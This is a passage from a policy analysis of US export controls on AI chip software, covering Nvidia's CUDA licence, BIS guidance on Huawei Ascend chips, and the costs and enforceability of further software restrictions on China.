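A private company can also restrict software through its licence. Nvidia's terms for CUDA forbid users from reverse-engineering the output of its tools to run it on other companies' chips. The clause drew wide attention in March 2024, when developers noticed it in the files that come with CUDA. It targets translation layers, which let compiled CUDA programs run on other hardware. It doesn't stop a lab from rewriting its own source code for Ascend, and Huawei chose not to make its chips compatible with CUDA. The clause could matter more to smaller Chinese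 chip makers that imitate CUDA, though one of them, Moore Threads, said in 2024 that it did not affect its tools.

### The guidance on using Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS found a way to act against Ascend without controlling software at all. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warns companies everywhere that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D may break US law. The argument has several steps:

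1. Huawei probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made on equipment that depends on American technology, so the chips are subject to the EAR.
2. Sending the designs to the factory and the finished chips back to Huawei therefore probably required licences.
3. Unless someone obtained those licences, the chips exist because of a violation.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of a violation to buy, sell, use, finance, transport or service the item concerned.

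BIS's publication of the guidance made it hard for a company to claim ignorance. The penalties include prison, fines and the loss of access to American exports. A company may still obtain a chip solely to analyse what it can do. The chips listed in the guidance are only examples, and the newer Ascend 950 also exceeds the performance limits for restricted chips.

Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, compares the method with BIS's 2022 list of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of US rules. BIS used the list to warn companies worldwide not to service those aircraft. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, also reports that BIS officials told industry groups that a company updating a program on an Ascend computer is servicing the chip if the program supports the chip's use.

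That reading could apply even to software covered by the publication exclusion. The exclusion puts code outside the EAR, but the offence would be servicing a chip, whatever the code's status. An American company that maintained Ascend support in an open-source serving engine might therefore break the law, even though anyone may lawfully download the code. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear and argues that BIS should put its interpretation in writing. The guidance doesn't mention software updates.

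So far the guidance seems to have changed little. Chinese labs ignore it, and China Telecom has publicly described training on thousands of 910Cs. China's commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that companies helping to enforce the guidance could break Chinese law. SGLang, an open-source project with many American contributors, still listed Huawei's type of chip as supported hardware in April 2026. Malaysia was considering the 910C for its national cloud sixteen months after the warning. The guidance may have had more influence on multinational companies, which have American business to lose. That influence would be hard to observe, because companies rarely announce which chips they decided not to buy.

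### The options that remain

| Option | Effect on China's compute | Enforceability | Cost to open source | Likely Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold Nvidia's updates and support | Some loss on Nvidia chips, none on Ascend | Partial, because copies spread | Low | Move to Ascend faster |
| Limit contributions to shared projects | Small | Poor under current law | High | Run separate versions |
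| Restrict engineers' private work on Ascend | Small | Good for Americans, poor for others | Low | Rely on engineers at home |
| Limit access to AI models that write kernels | Moderate at first | Partial, because users can hide | Low | Use Chinese models |
| Tighten controls on chip-design software | Slower new chips, no change to CANN | Good for updates, poor for old copies | Low | Restrict rare earths and develop its own tools |

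Withholding Nvidia's software updates from China would impair the Nvidia chips there without directly affecting Huawei's Ascend chips. Suppose Nvidia chips provide 60% of China's rated compute at 40% utilisation, and Chinese chips provide the rest at 30%. If losing updates lowered utilisation of the Nvidia chips to 36%, China's effective compute would fall by about 7%. But if the cut-off also pushed labs to work harder on Ascend, raising utilisation of the Chinese chips from 30% to 36% would cancel the loss. The measure would also undermine the dependence on CUDA that supporters of chip sales want to preserve.

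**Limiting contributions** offers the worst trade-off between harm and benefit. American companies would lose Chinese contributions to shared projects, while Chinese labs would keep every version already published. A narrower proposal concerns Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary. In March 2026, the leaders of the House committee on China asked the administration to place it under the same restrictions as its parent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Urge US Agencies to Rein In Huawei’s American Unit* (2026).

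The concern is partly about Futurewei's influence over open-source software. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to the company about its role in the Linux Foundation and other bodies, and the Washington Examiner's *Congress is investigating this company for aiding the CCP* reported that one of its engineers was on the board of the foundation behind the Rust programming language. Putting Futurewei on the Entity List would make it harder for American companies to share secret technology with it. Its engineers could still read and use public code, so the effect on CANN would probably be slight.

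Restricting engineers' work has a better precedent. In October 2022, BIS barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. BIS has also warned Americans about helping to train AI models for Chinese companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, though the rules on such help focus on weapons and military intelligence. A rule against private engineering work on Huawei's Ascend chips would be enforceable, because employers know who their staff are. But it would have little effect, because the best-documented improvements came from engineers at Huawei, China Telecom, DeepSeek and Chinese research institutes.

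**Limiting access to AI models** could matter more, because agents are starting to replace scarce kernel programmers. ForgeTrain's usual agents raised utilisation by 33% when tuning a small model for Ascend, compared with 8% in a separate test with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If most of that difference came from the agent's quality, access to the best models is valuable. But Chinese models are improving, so the benefit of denying access would shrink.

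American labs already restrict Chinese access to their models. OpenAI blocked its API in China in 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in 2025. Users can get around these limits through resellers and foreign accounts. A lab can watch for requests to optimise kernels for Ascend chips, but these look much like other programming tasks once the user removes the chip's name. A legal ban would also need new rules, because using a model over the internet is not normally an export of its software.

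**Chip-design software** is the most controllable item in the table, but restricting it affects future chips, not the programs that run on existing ones. Huawei is already on the Entity List, so a wider control would mainly affect other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head. It would also cover new AI design tools. Synopsys announced a model for chip design with OpenAI in September 2026 and is exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to offer similar tools in China, according to 凤凰网. Synopsys's product chief said companies now need to finish designing a chip in under a year. If AI tools make that possible, denying them would set Chinese designers back more than the 2025 restriction did.

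### Whether any of this is worth trying

The argument for software controls is that even a short delay would deprive China of a lot of computing. By the break-even calculation for chip sales, China loses 180,000 H100-years for each year that its own chips stay at 30% utilisation instead of 40%. With a six-month delay, it would therefore lose 90,000 H100-years, as much work as 45,000 H200s would do in five years at 40% utilisation. With a two-month delay, it would lose the work of 15,000 H200s over the same period. The United States could cause such a delay just by making good engineering help harder to find, even if it did not stop every copy of a program.

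None of the options seems likely to delay all of China's accelerator software by six months. The Shenzhen team took one month to reach stable training at more than 30%, apparently without American help. A control that slowed only the few projects with American engineers would produce a small fraction of the 90,000 H100-years, and its drawbacks would begin immediately.

*Backfire* (2025), a report by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that US restrictions have already helped Huawei and hurt American companies. The earlier comparison of compute gained and lost suggests that this is overstated for chips. The argument is stronger for software, because a software control would withhold little. Such a control would also conflict with the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for exporting America's "full AI technology stack", including software, to allied countries, as the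 law firm Miller & Chevalier notes. Foreign customers would have less reason to adopt that stack if Washington might later restrict the software.

A narrow rule would avoid most of these drawbacks. BIS could forbid private engineering help for listed Chinese chip makers and state that publishing code, or reviewing it in public, does not count as servicing a chip. American companies would know what they may do, and open-source projects could continue as before. The rule would slow CANN only slightly, so it would not be worth giving up tighter controls on memory or chipmaking equipment to get it.
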